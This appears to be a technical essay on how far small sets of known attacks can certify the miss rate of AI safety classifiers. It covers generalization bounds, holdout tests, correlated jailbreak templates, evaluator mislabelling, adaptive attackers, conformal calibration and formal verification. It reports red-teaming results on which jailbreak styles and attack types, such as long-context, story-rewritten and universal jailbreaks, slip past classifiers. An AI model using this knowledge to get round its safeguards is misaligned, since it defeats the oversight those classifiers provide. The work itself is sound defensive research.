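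Fine-tuning changes the language model itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to some of the model's weight matrices. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calculates that a common setup, a rank-16 adapter on Llama-2 7B, has 8.4 million adjustable values, compared with 6.7 billion in the full model. If each value has 16 bits, a finite-class bound of 10% would require about 880 million positives for the adapter and about 700 billion for the full model, even with no training misses.

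The table assumes no misses under either method. The middle column is what the positives are allowed to decide.

| Classifier | Chosen using the positives | Capacity bound, 60 positives | Holdout bound, 30 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a fixed score | Threshold | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Prompted model | One of 10 prompts | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Prompted model | One of 1,000 prompts | 15.2% | 9.5% |
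| Sparse probe | One of 4,096 activations, direction, threshold | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| Sparse probe | Ten of 4,096 activations, weights, threshold | 95% | 9.5% |
| Dense linear probe | 4,096 weights, threshold | 100% | 9.5% |
| Attention probe | About 8,200 weights | 100% | 9.5% |
| Low-rank fine-tuned model | 8.4 million values | 100% | 9.5% |
| Fully fine-tuned model | 6.7 billion values | 100% | 9.5% |

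The 100% entries are for bounds that apply the same penalty to every classifier in the class. For a dense probe that separates all 60 attacks by a margin of 0.5, the PAC-Bayes margin bound would be about 27%, still nearly three times the holdout figure.

*Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) gives a better rate for a restricted kind of LoRA with random factors. Ignoring logarithms, the gap between training and true error shrinks as √r/√N for rank r and N examples. The paper shows that this rate is the best possible, up to constants, under its assumptions about the data. For rank 16 and 60 examples, the expression is 0.52 before constants and logarithms, which is too large for a usable bound.

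### VC dimensions of neural networks

A deep network can have a VC dimension much larger than its number of weights. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, study networks with W weights in L layers whose units compute piecewise linear functions, such as the common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They prove that the largest VC dimension of such a network lies between

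c × W × L × log(W/L) and C × W × L × log W

for some constants c and C. Depth therefore adds capacity even when the number of weights stays the same. With units that output only a few fixed values, by contrast, the dimension grows as W log W however many layers there are.

A network can shatter more points than it has weights. The proof of the lower bound stores many labels in a single weight, as the binary digits of one number, and uses the later layers to read out the digit for each input. This construction improves on earlier ones by reading several digits at a time. Ordinary training is unlikely to find weights like these, but VC dimension takes every possible setting of the weights into account.

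The paper also gives an upper bound with explicit constants. A small network probe with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and about 410,000 weights has a VC dimension of at most about 10.9 million by this formula. For a ReLU network the size of Llama-2 7B, with 32 layers, W × L × log W is in the trillions. Neither figure strictly applies to language models, because the theorem covers only piecewise polynomial units and attention layers use exponentials.

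With 60 positives, none of this makes any difference, because the VC bound is already at its worst for the dense linear probe.

### A large model that the labels never touched

If the developer of a prompted language model fixed the prompt and threshold before seeing the 60 positives, all 60 are a holdout set and the bound can be as low as 4.9%, even though the model may have hundreds of billions of weights. This makes prompted models a hard case for the rule the table seems to support, that richer models call for a holdout set and simpler ones for a capacity bound.

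By contrast, the filter that flags any of up to ten phrases from a list of 1,000 is a trivial program, but its bound was 61.3% because the developer used the positives to pick the phrases. The bound depends on how much the labels influenced the choice, measured in bits, and not on the size of the model. Picking one of 20 classifiers takes 4.3 bits. With 60 clean positives, that is the most a developer can use before a half split gives a smaller bound. The limit is 17.3 bits when the alternative is a test on 12 positives.

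Many real classifiers lie between these cases. Some developers paste a few example attacks into the prompt, which works like a sample-compression scheme. If they paste in five of the 60 examples and the classifier catches the other 55, the bound depends on how they chose the five, even though the resulting prompt might be the same. It is 5.3% if they picked the five at random beforehand, and 34% if they tried different sets until one worked.

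The argument also needs the pretrained model to be independent of the 60 positives, which can be hard to check. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, note that the bound for an image classifier may be invalid if the pretrained model has already trained on the examples. They could not rule this out for the model they used, because its training data are not public. Jailbreaks copied from a public website may well be in a language model's training data, along with discussions of why they are harmful. Attacks that a company collected privately are less likely to have this problem, provided they have never been used in training.

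### Bounds for prompts

Akinwande and colleagues wanted to know why people can tune prompts on a training set without much overfitting. Their classifiers use CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Each class has a short text prompt, and the classifier assigns an image to the class whose prompt matches it best. A greedy search builds the prompts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it tries all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary and keeps the one that gives the fewest training errors.

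With K classes, prompts of L tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(LK) possible classifiers. This class is finite, so the union bound applies. A second bound, from PAC-Bayes, uses the language model LLaMA-7B as its prior, so a prompt with a high probability under LLaMA has a small penalty and a string of unrelated tokens has a large one.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training images, the best prompts found by search had a test error of 2.8%. The finite-class bound was 12.8% and the PAC-Bayes bound was 6.3%. On ImageNet, handcrafted prompts had a test error of 25.6% and a PAC-Bayes bound of 31.9%. These bounds are unusually tight for capacity bounds. An experiment with deliberately corrupted training labels supports the idea that prompts are hard to overfit. As the researchers corrupted more labels, training accuracy fell together with test accuracy, so the search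 was not simply memorising the errors.

The results with only 20 images per class are closer to our developer's situation.

| Classifier, 20 images per class | Test error | Finite-class bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched prompts | 13.8% | 167.5% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, linear probe | 3.8% | – | 259.1% |
| CIFAR-100, searched prompts | 36.7% | 180.1% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100, linear probe | 19.8% | – | 371.5% |

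The linear probe on CLIP's features was much more accurate, but its bound was useless. A developer who chose the classifier with the lower bound would have deployed one that made more than three times as many errors on CIFAR-10 as the probe. A holdout set would have avoided this. If a probe trained on 100 of the 200 CIFAR-10 images got 4 of the other 100 wrong, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 8.9%.

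Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, try to make prompt bounds useful for small samples. They prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments, a task close to a safety classifier's, using 150 to 300 labelled examples. Their main idea is to improve the prior. Before computing how likely a prompt is, they give the language model a sentence explaining that a prompt for classifying hate speech follows. They also search for prompts by minimising the bound instead of the training error.

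The prompt "Is this hate speech?" gave the best result, with a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence and a test error of 11.2%. Without the explanatory sentence, the best bound was 88.2%. The paper acknowledges that 46.8% is probably too high to be useful. Prompts chosen this way had slightly lower test errors, but the confidence intervals overlap.

Their prompt probabilities give bounds for the developer with 60 positives. Under the informed prior, "Is this hate speech?" has a penalty of 17.4 nats, so its Occam bound would be 28.8% if it missed none of the positives. A longer prompt that the search had optimised for accuracy, with a list of protected characteristics and a clause about intent, has a penalty of 83.3 nats, and its bound would be 76.2% with no misses. The penalty does not apply to a longer policy that someone wrote before seeing the data.

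One example from the study is the handcrafted prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?", whose bound under the informed prior was 149.7%. The PAC-Bayes bound includes a penalty for the prompt's wording whether or not the labels influenced it. If the person who wrote the prompt had not consulted the labelled comments, the ordinary holdout bound would apply to all of them. With 20 errors in 100 comments, that bound would be about 26% at the same confidence level.

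### Bounds for language models

For models with adjustable weights, the tightest capacity bounds are description-length bounds on heavily compressed models.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language model pretraining. They trained versions of GPT-2 in which a short vector of trainable parameters determines every change to the weights, through fixed random matrices and then a low-rank adapter (LoRA). They rounded these parameters to a few levels and compressed them. For a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens, they proved that the smallest model's top prediction for the next token is wrong at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bounds were vacuous for LoRA without the extra compression and for GPT-2 trained in the usual way.

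The bound barely changed with model size, from 96.4% at 124 million parameters to 96.5% at 849 million, because the penalty depends on the length of the description of what training changed. This agrees with the prompted-model case. However, compression reduced quality, and the compressed models often wrote ungrammatical text.

In the same paper, the experiment closest to training a safety classifier fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on two tasks: deciding whether two questions mean the same thing (the QQP data set) and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA). The error bound was 35.3% for QQP and 38.9% for CoLA. With random starting weights, the bounds were 71.7% and 53.4%, so pretraining tightens the bound as well as improving the classifier. But QQP has about 364,000 training pairs, while CoLA has only about 8,500 sentences, roughly 70% of them acceptable. A classifier that accepts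 every CoLA sentence therefore has an error rate of around 30%, which is lower than the 38.9% bound.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), many of the same researchers got much larger models under the limit by counting tokens instead of documents. They used an inequality for sequences of dependent events, so the tokens need not be independent. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they obtained non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which they compressed only by rounding its weights to between two and four bits. At two bits per weight, that model takes about 140 billion bits, or roughly an eighth of a bit per token.

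The guarantee covers only new next tokens after contexts that occurred in the training data, averaged over those contexts. It does not cover new contexts. Our developer could not use the same method to turn 60 attacks into thousands of examples. An attack may contain 500 tokens, but the classifier gives it one verdict, and the developer needs to know how the classifier will do on attacks it has not seen.

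Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply compression bounds to a more recent kind of fine-tuning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. They first train a large LoRA adapter, then train a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny adapter has 3,984 adjustable values, each rounded to one of five levels. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the tiny adapter, not on how the researchers found it or how much capacity they used in the search.

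For a tiny adapter on a model with 4 billion parameters, this method gave lower bounds on accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The bounds were 6 to 11 points below the adapter's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. An ordinary LoRA adapter on the same model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. The data sets had between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts.

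Sixty positives would be far too few. Five levels take 2.3 bits per parameter, so the adapter needs about 9,250 bits before further compression. To bound the miss rate at 10% with no training misses, a developer would need about 61,000 positives. Finding them at the prevalence in our example would require labelling about 100 million inputs.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for a model tested on data that had no influence on its selection. This removes the compression penalty, leaving Hoeffding's holdout bound with a small allowance for the randomness of the model's answers. With 4,096 fresh prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin would be about 2.4 points. That is less than half the smallest gap in their main results, and the test set would be at most 1% of the size of the training data. Their compression-based method is still useful for explaining why fine-tuning generalises, or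 when fresh prompts cannot be collected.

Their technique allows smaller adapters, with as few as one adjustable number. If the developer fixed five possible values for that number in advance and the resulting classifier missed none of the 60 positives, the bound would be 7.4%, lower than the holdout bound from a half split. It is unclear whether adjusting one number is enough for a model to learn to recognise a new kind of attack.

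The number of bits a task needs seems to depend on the model as well as the data. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed trained LoRA adapters and measured the smallest file that preserved 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The same data sets required quite different file sizes on different base models, and the ranking of the data sets by file size also changed. A base model that already handles most attacks might therefore need only a short correction. In one of their tests, an adapter for Mistral-7B kept 86% of its improvement at about one bit per value. Even at that rate, the rank-16 adapter for Llama-2 7B would take 8.4 million bits, and a 10% bound would require about 55 million positives.

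Compression can improve a classifier's underlying model. When David and colleagues trained an adapter on mathematics problems paired with the wrong explanations, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 23.7%, and compressing the adapter raised it to 82.9%. These are measurements of behaviour, not error bounds, but they suggest that short descriptions do not always reduce accuracy.

### Limits of uniform convergence

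There is reason to doubt that better mathematics will eventually close the gap for large models. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter found that published bounds for deep networks can fail to shrink as the training set grows, even though error on new data falls. They argued that the fault lies in uniform convergence itself, the requirement that training and true error be close for every classifier in a class at once.

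In their examples, limiting the class to the classifiers that training actually produces does not make the bound useful. A simplified version of the linear one, adapted to the running example, shows why. Suppose each attack has one informative feature, always equal to 6.22, and 10,000 noise features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner adds up the feature vectors of the 60 training attacks to get its weights, and flags an input if the weighted sum of its features is positive.

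For a new attack, the informative feature contributes about 2,320 to this classifier's sum, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 775, so the classifier misses only about 0.13% of new attacks. If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the 60 training attacks, the reversed attacks are exactly as probable as the originals, because the noise is symmetric. But the weights contain the original noise, and multiplying it by its reverse contributes about −10,000 to each sum, which outweighs the 2,320 from the informative feature, so the classifier misses all 60 reversed attacks.

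So for every typical training set, there is an equally typical set on which the resulting classifier gets every example wrong. A bound that holds for all typical samples and all the classifiers trained on them must cover these pairs, so its margin must be nearly 100 percentage points, even though the actual difference between training and true error is about 0.1 points.

This problem doesn't affect the holdout method, because its bound doesn't depend on that pairing. Trained on 30 attacks, the same learner would miss about 1.7% of new ones. It would catch all 30 withheld attacks about 60% of the time, and in that case the bound on its miss rate would be 9.5%.

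On the reversed attacks, the observed miss rate is far above the true one, but the developer of a safety classifier worries only about it being too low. The argument rules out a useful guarantee that the two rates are close in both directions, but it leaves open a one-sided guarantee that the true miss rate is seldom much higher than the observed one. Proving the one-sided guarantee for this learner, though, would require knowing that nearly every classifier it produces is good, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

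Later work on language models partly addresses the criticism. Lotfi and Finzi accept that a network flexible enough to fit random noise cannot have a useful uniform bound over its whole class. They use a prior that gives less weight to complicated solutions, so a network that could have memorised noise but found a compressible solution gets a smaller bound on its error. In the prompt study, which Kolter co-authored, a plain finite-class bound came within ten points of the true error on CIFAR-10, because prompts are a small enough class for uniform convergence to work. Both approaches depend on tens of thousands of examples or more.

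## New attacks, synthetic examples and wrong labels

Every bound so far assumes that the 60 positives are independent draws from the population of attacks the classifier will meet, and that their labels are correct. Real collections of attacks often violate all of these conditions. The formulas still produce a number, but that number may no longer bound the miss rate in deployment.

### Sixty prompts from six templates

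Suppose the 60 positives come from six jailbreak templates, reusable text that can carry any harmful request, with ten requests in each. If the developer splits the prompts at random into 30 for training and 30 for testing, about five from each template end up on each side. The classifier can then catch the test prompts just by recognising the templates. If it catches all 30, the bound of 9.5% is valid for new requests in the same six templates, but not for attacks that use a new template.

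To measure performance on new templates, the developer has to withhold whole templates from training. Training on three templates and testing on three others still leaves 30 test prompts. But if the classifier either catches every prompt in a template or misses every one, the 30 prompts count as only three independent tests, and the bound with no misses is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63.2%. This bound is valid even when outcomes within a template vary, because the developer could have picked one prompt from each withheld template in advance and counted only those three.

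The other 27 prompts may add some information. The survey-statistics correction for grouped examples gives a bound of roughly 17% if outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.1, and 42% if the correlation is 0.5. Three templates are too few to estimate the correlation, so a cautious developer would report 63.2%.

Capacity bounds get worse in the same way. The table gives bounds on the miss rate for attacks from new templates, assuming no misses.

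| Method | 60 independent attacks | 6 templates of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a fixed score, set on all positives | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| Best of 10 prompts for a language model, chosen on all positives | 8.5% | 58.6% |
| Holdout test on half the positives | 9.5% | 63.2% |

To certify a miss rate of 10% with a holdout test, the developer would need 29 withheld templates and no misses. Adding requests to the existing templates would not help.

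Examples can overlap extensively. Kramár and colleagues built 2,147 long test prompts by inserting harmful requests into large amounts of code, then excluded 1,711 of them after finding that they matched requests in the short training prompts. Their 17,108 jailbreak test prompts also contain far fewer than 17,108 independent requests, since the researchers made them by applying published techniques to at most 918 short attacks.

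*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the effective number of jailbreaks from the techniques they use. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that either uses. If all jailbreaks have equal weight, the effective number is the square of the actual number, divided by the sum of the overlaps over all ordered pairs, including each jailbreak paired with itself.

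Any two of the developer's 60 prompts that come from the same template have an overlap of 1. If prompts from different templates have no overlap, the overlaps sum to 600 and the effective number is 3,600/600, or 6. If they have an overlap of 0.2, the effective number falls to 3. Timm and colleagues use the formula to estimate an attacker's costs, not to bound an error rate, and shared techniques only roughly predict whether a classifier will miss the same prompts. But the developer can compute the effective number before any testing, so it helps in deciding which prompts to withhold together.

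### A different population of attacks

Even 60 fully independent attacks represent only the population they came from. Kramár and colleagues designed their Gemini study to test what happens outside the sampled population. They trained most of their probes on short attacks and multi-turn conversations, along with benign prompts. The validation data they used to set thresholds and choose between random seeds contained only short attacks and ordinary short benign prompts.

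The test data included three kinds of attack absent from the training and validation data: requests inserted into very long prompts, short attacks altered with known jailbreak techniques, and short attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three data sets. The ordinary benign prompts in the validation set included no coding prompts, while those in the test set were all coding prompts, so the researchers could not tune a threshold to the test traffic.

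The table gives the miss rates for a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, the attention probe the researchers chose for further experiments, and two prompted language models.

| Attack type | Linear probe | Selected attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Multi-turn | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
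| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |
| Long-context | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% |

A holdout bound for the linear probe, computed from the short attacks, would be no more than 17% at 95% confidence. That bound would be correct for short attacks, but the probe missed almost every long one. Testing on more short attacks would have made the bound more precise without making it apply to long attacks. A capacity bound computed from short training attacks would have the same problem.

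The probe failed on long prompts because averaging over hundreds of thousands of words dilutes a short harmful request. The selected probe, trained only on short attacks, instead computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts reduced the long-context miss rate further, to 1.34%, but multiplied the training cost by 22.

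Testing on one type of data can also miss differences between classifiers. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical miss rates on short attacks, but the probe missed twice as many of the stories and far fewer of the known jailbreaks. False alarm rates can vary even more across types of data. One of the study's other probes flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts and 82.14% of ordinary long ones.

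A developer can allow for unfamiliar attacks by assuming the worst about them. If at most a share s of future attacks come from outside the tested population, the overall miss rate is at most

(1 − s) × bound + s.

With a holdout bound of 9.5% and s = 20%, this is 27.6%. However, the 60 examples contain no information about s, which depends on what attackers decide to do.

Testing each type of attack separately would at least reveal known weaknesses, but splitting 60 positives among the types leaves too few of each for a tight bound. With ten positives for each of six types and no misses, the 95% upper bound on each type's miss rate would be 25.9%, or 38.0% if all six bounds have to hold at once with 95% confidence.

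### Training on generated attacks

A developer with few real attacks can have a language model write synthetic ones. The first Constitutional Classifiers learned from such data, and Cunningham and colleagues trained their successors the same way. Their generated examples follow a constitution, a written set of rules about which content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is harmful.

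Training on synthetic attacks leaves all 60 real attacks for testing. If the finished classifier misses none of them, the holdout bound is 4.9%. The bound is valid however unrealistic the synthetic attacks are. If they teach the classifier the wrong thing, it will miss real attacks in the test and the bound will rise.

A capacity bound computed on generated attacks applies only to further attacks from the same generator with the same instructions. Suppose a linear classifier on ten features catches all of 100,000 generated attacks. If these are independent draws from the generator, the general VC formula bounds the classifier's miss rate on such attacks at 3.5%. The classifier could still miss every real attack of a kind that the generator never produces. Generating ten million examples would lower the bound to about 0.4% without adding any information about real attacks.

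A capacity bound is most useful here for setting the threshold. If the developer trains the model on generated attacks and uses the 60 real ones only to set the threshold just low enough to catch them all, the exact threshold bound of 4.9% applies to real attacks. The developer has to keep the 60 out of the generation process, because pasting some of them into the generator's instructions, or adding topics to the constitution after reading the misses, would turn them into training data.

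Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) provide some evidence in *Conf-Guard* that generated attacks can be much easier to catch than attacks written by people. They tested systems that monitor a conversation and end it when it looks dangerous. With each threshold set to stop 5% of benign conversations, 3.4% of attacks by a GPT model succeeded against their best system, compared with 47.2% of attacks written by people. The benign conversations also differed between the two data sets, so not all of the gap is due to the attacks.

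### Wrong labels

Developers often measure misses by attacking a guarded model and checking whether its replies are harmful. Experts cannot read thousands of replies, so developers usually use an automated evaluator to judge which attacks succeeded. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI compared their evaluator with human judgements of 600 attempted jailbreaks. It labelled as failures 58 of the 246 attempts that people considered successful (23.6%), and labelled as successes 8 of the 354 that people considered failures (2.3%).

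The human labels were uncertain too. By the first labels, the evaluator had missed 74 of 260 successes, or 28.5%. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 replies where the evaluator and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either label, and changed 18 of the human labels. They did not review the 516 replies where the two agreed, so any shared mistakes remain.

The rate of 23.6% also depends on how the researchers chose the sample. All the successes came from a group of 400 attempts in which they balanced the evaluator's positive and negative verdicts. The evaluator called 206 of these attempts failures, but 58 of those had succeeded. If the evaluator called only 10% of attempts successful and each kind of verdict was as reliable as in this sample, it would miss about 72% of the true successes.

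Suppose the developer uses an evaluator with the reported error rates and counts an attack as missed if it gets a harmful reply. For a true miss rate q, the expected measured rate is

0.764 × q + 0.023 × (1 − q).

A true rate of 1% then appears as 3.0%, 10% as 9.7%, and 30% as 24.5%. The evaluator's two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. The classifier looks worse than it is below that rate and better than it is above it.

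If the evaluator finds no successes among 30 attacks, the 9.5% bound still needs a correction because it covers only the misses the evaluator would have noticed. Dividing by the evaluator's estimated detection rate of 0.764 gives 12.4%. The 95% interval for the evaluator's miss rate extends to 29.3%. Allowing for this, and splitting the 5% chance of failure between the two sources of uncertainty, raises the bound to 16.4%. The developer still has to assume that the evaluator is as accurate on these attacks as on the ones in the audit.

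The number of wrong labels also depends on the evaluator. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human labels, using the same judge model for the five that needed one. In one data set, people had judged 73 of 330 replies to be successful jailbreaks. The published scores imply that JADES, which divides a request into parts and scores each one, missed 6 of the 73 and wrongly counted 10 failures as successes. They also imply that the JailbreakBench evaluator, which asks for a single overall verdict, missed 18 and wrongly counted 30 failures as successes.

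Labelling errors are more serious when they determine which inputs the developer treats as attacks. Suppose the 60 positives come from an automated search of ordinary traffic that misses 23.6% of attacks. About 19 more attacks are then among the 100,000 examples labelled benign, and training teaches the classifier to pass them. If the classifier misses 5% of the kind of attack the search finds and all of the kind the search overlooks, its true miss rate is 27.4%, but a test on the 60 positives would measure about 5%. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the supposedly benign examples at random would have less than a one in five chance of finding any of the 19.

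Mislabelling benign prompts as attacks makes the bound too high. If three of 60 prompts labelled as attacks are benign and the classifier correctly passes them, the developer counts three misses and reports a bound of 12.4%. With correct labels, there would be no misses among the 57 real attacks, and the bound would be 5.1%. Such mistakes do more damage when the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score of any prompt labelled as an attack, because one mislabelled benign prompt could make the classifier flag a large share of ordinary traffic.

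### Attackers who adapt

People who attack a deployed classifier can see which attempts fail and adjust the next one. The attacks then depend on the classifier, so there is no fixed distribution from which the developer could have drawn a test set.

Attack success rates can depend heavily on who chooses the attacks, even before anyone adapts them to a particular model. Timm and colleagues combined known techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and had one experienced tester assemble another 500 from the same techniques. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Against Grok 4.5, universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of the random set and 77% of the tester's set. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, they made up 1.8% and 46%.

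Neither set contained a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding none among the 1,000 random jailbreaks gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share that work. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 had been sampled uniformly from 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 could still work, and an attacker needs only one. The study also left out methods that refine an attack against the live model. These methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

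A persistent attacker can get through even when the average miss rate is low. If each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to search for weaknesses and measured how quickly they found them. The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older Constitutional Classifiers in about 695,000 queries. In a newer version, which reads each reply together with the prompt, they found 2 in about 226,000 queries, less than half the rate. But with so few discoveries, the difference could be due to chance. If both systems were equally vulnerable and the discoveries were independent, testers would find two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the newer system about a quarter of the time.

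The results also depend on who searches for jailbreaks. Testers in the paid programme found no jailbreak that made a later two-stage version answer all the target questions in detail. Experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A developer can recover a valid bound by sampling attackers instead of attacks. For example, the developer could recruit 30 people at random from a pool and give each the same amount of time to attack a fixed classifier, letting them adapt their attacks as they go. If none succeeds, the share of that pool who would succeed under the same conditions is at most 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The attackers must work independently, because one person who shared a successful method could change the outcome for all the others. The bound does not cover people with more time, better tools or more skill than those in the pool.

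### What conformal calibration guarantees

Zhang and colleagues' Conf-Guard uses conformal prediction, a method for choosing a threshold that guarantees an average error rate. It tracks a safety score through each conversation and ends the conversation when the score crosses the threshold. The developer picks a target γ and uses a calibration set of malicious conversations to set the threshold. The system then has a probability of at least γ of stopping a new malicious conversation before the user sees a harmful reply.

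With n calibration conversations and a target of γ, the threshold has to stop at least (n + 1) × γ of the conversations in time. For 60 conversations and γ = 95%, this is 57.95, so the threshold has to stop 58 and can miss two. With fewer than 19 conversations, no threshold can meet a 95% target, and the system has to block everything.

The guarantee resembles the threshold bound but is weaker, because its probability averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For a continuous score, a classifier calibrated on 60 conversations misses an average of 3/61, or 4.9%, of attacks, but about 42% of calibration sets would produce a classifier that misses more than 5%. With two misses in 60, the binomial bound limits the miss rate of the developer's particular classifier to 10.1%, at 95% confidence.

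Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the conversations does not change their joint probability. I.i.d. conversations are exchangeable, and so are conversations with attackers picked at random from a finite pool. Turns within a conversation can depend on each other, so the guarantee still holds when attackers change tactics during a conversation. It does not cover an attacker who learns from blocked conversations and returns with a better attack, because the new conversation is not exchangeable with the calibration set.

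Zhang and colleagues found no violations of the guarantee in 78 combinations of data set, classifier and setting. When they calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others, the guarantee held for most classifiers but failed for some. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a classifier with weak scores can meet any target by stopping most benign conversations too.

### What formal verification guarantees

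Formal verification tries to prove that a classifier flags every input in some region, so the proof requires no sampling and does not depend on the attacker's strategy. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply it to three toxic-text classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. No one knows how to describe all harmful prompts as a region of text, so they define the region using the numbers that reach the classifier's last layer. They run 10,000 known harmful examples through the model and enclose the resulting points in a box.

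The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A higher sum means a higher harm score. The lowest score in the box is therefore at the corner where each number takes its smallest allowed value if its weight is positive and its largest if its weight is negative. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. This check is exact and takes one short calculation.

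All three classifiers failed, whether the researchers used one box or several smaller ones. A failure does not prove that an attack exists, because there may be no text that produces the numbers at the corner. But some of the known harmful examples scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below every threshold in the study. A box fails if it contains an example the classifier misses, so running the classifier on the examples would have shown that these boxes would fail.

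Kezins and colleagues also fit bell-shaped distributions to the harmful points and calculate how much of the fitted probability lies above the threshold. For the Llama classifier this was 80%, which implies a miss rate of 20%. These figures are exact for the fitted distribution, but that distribution may be a poor match for real prompts. The Llama threshold equals the lowest score among 100 harmful test prompts. If those prompts are a fair sample, the threshold argument bounds the miss rate at 3.0% with 95% confidence, which is incompatible with a miss rate of 20%.

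With their thresholds set the same way, the other two classifiers flagged many benign prompts. To catch all 100 harmful test prompts, BERT had to flag 59 of 100 benign ones and GPT-2 had to flag 83.

A successful certificate would hold against any attacker, but only for attacks whose internal numbers fall inside the verified region. Estimating how many attacks do so still requires a holdout set. For the Llama classifier, a single box drawn around 9,900 harmful examples contained only 23 of the 100 withheld examples.
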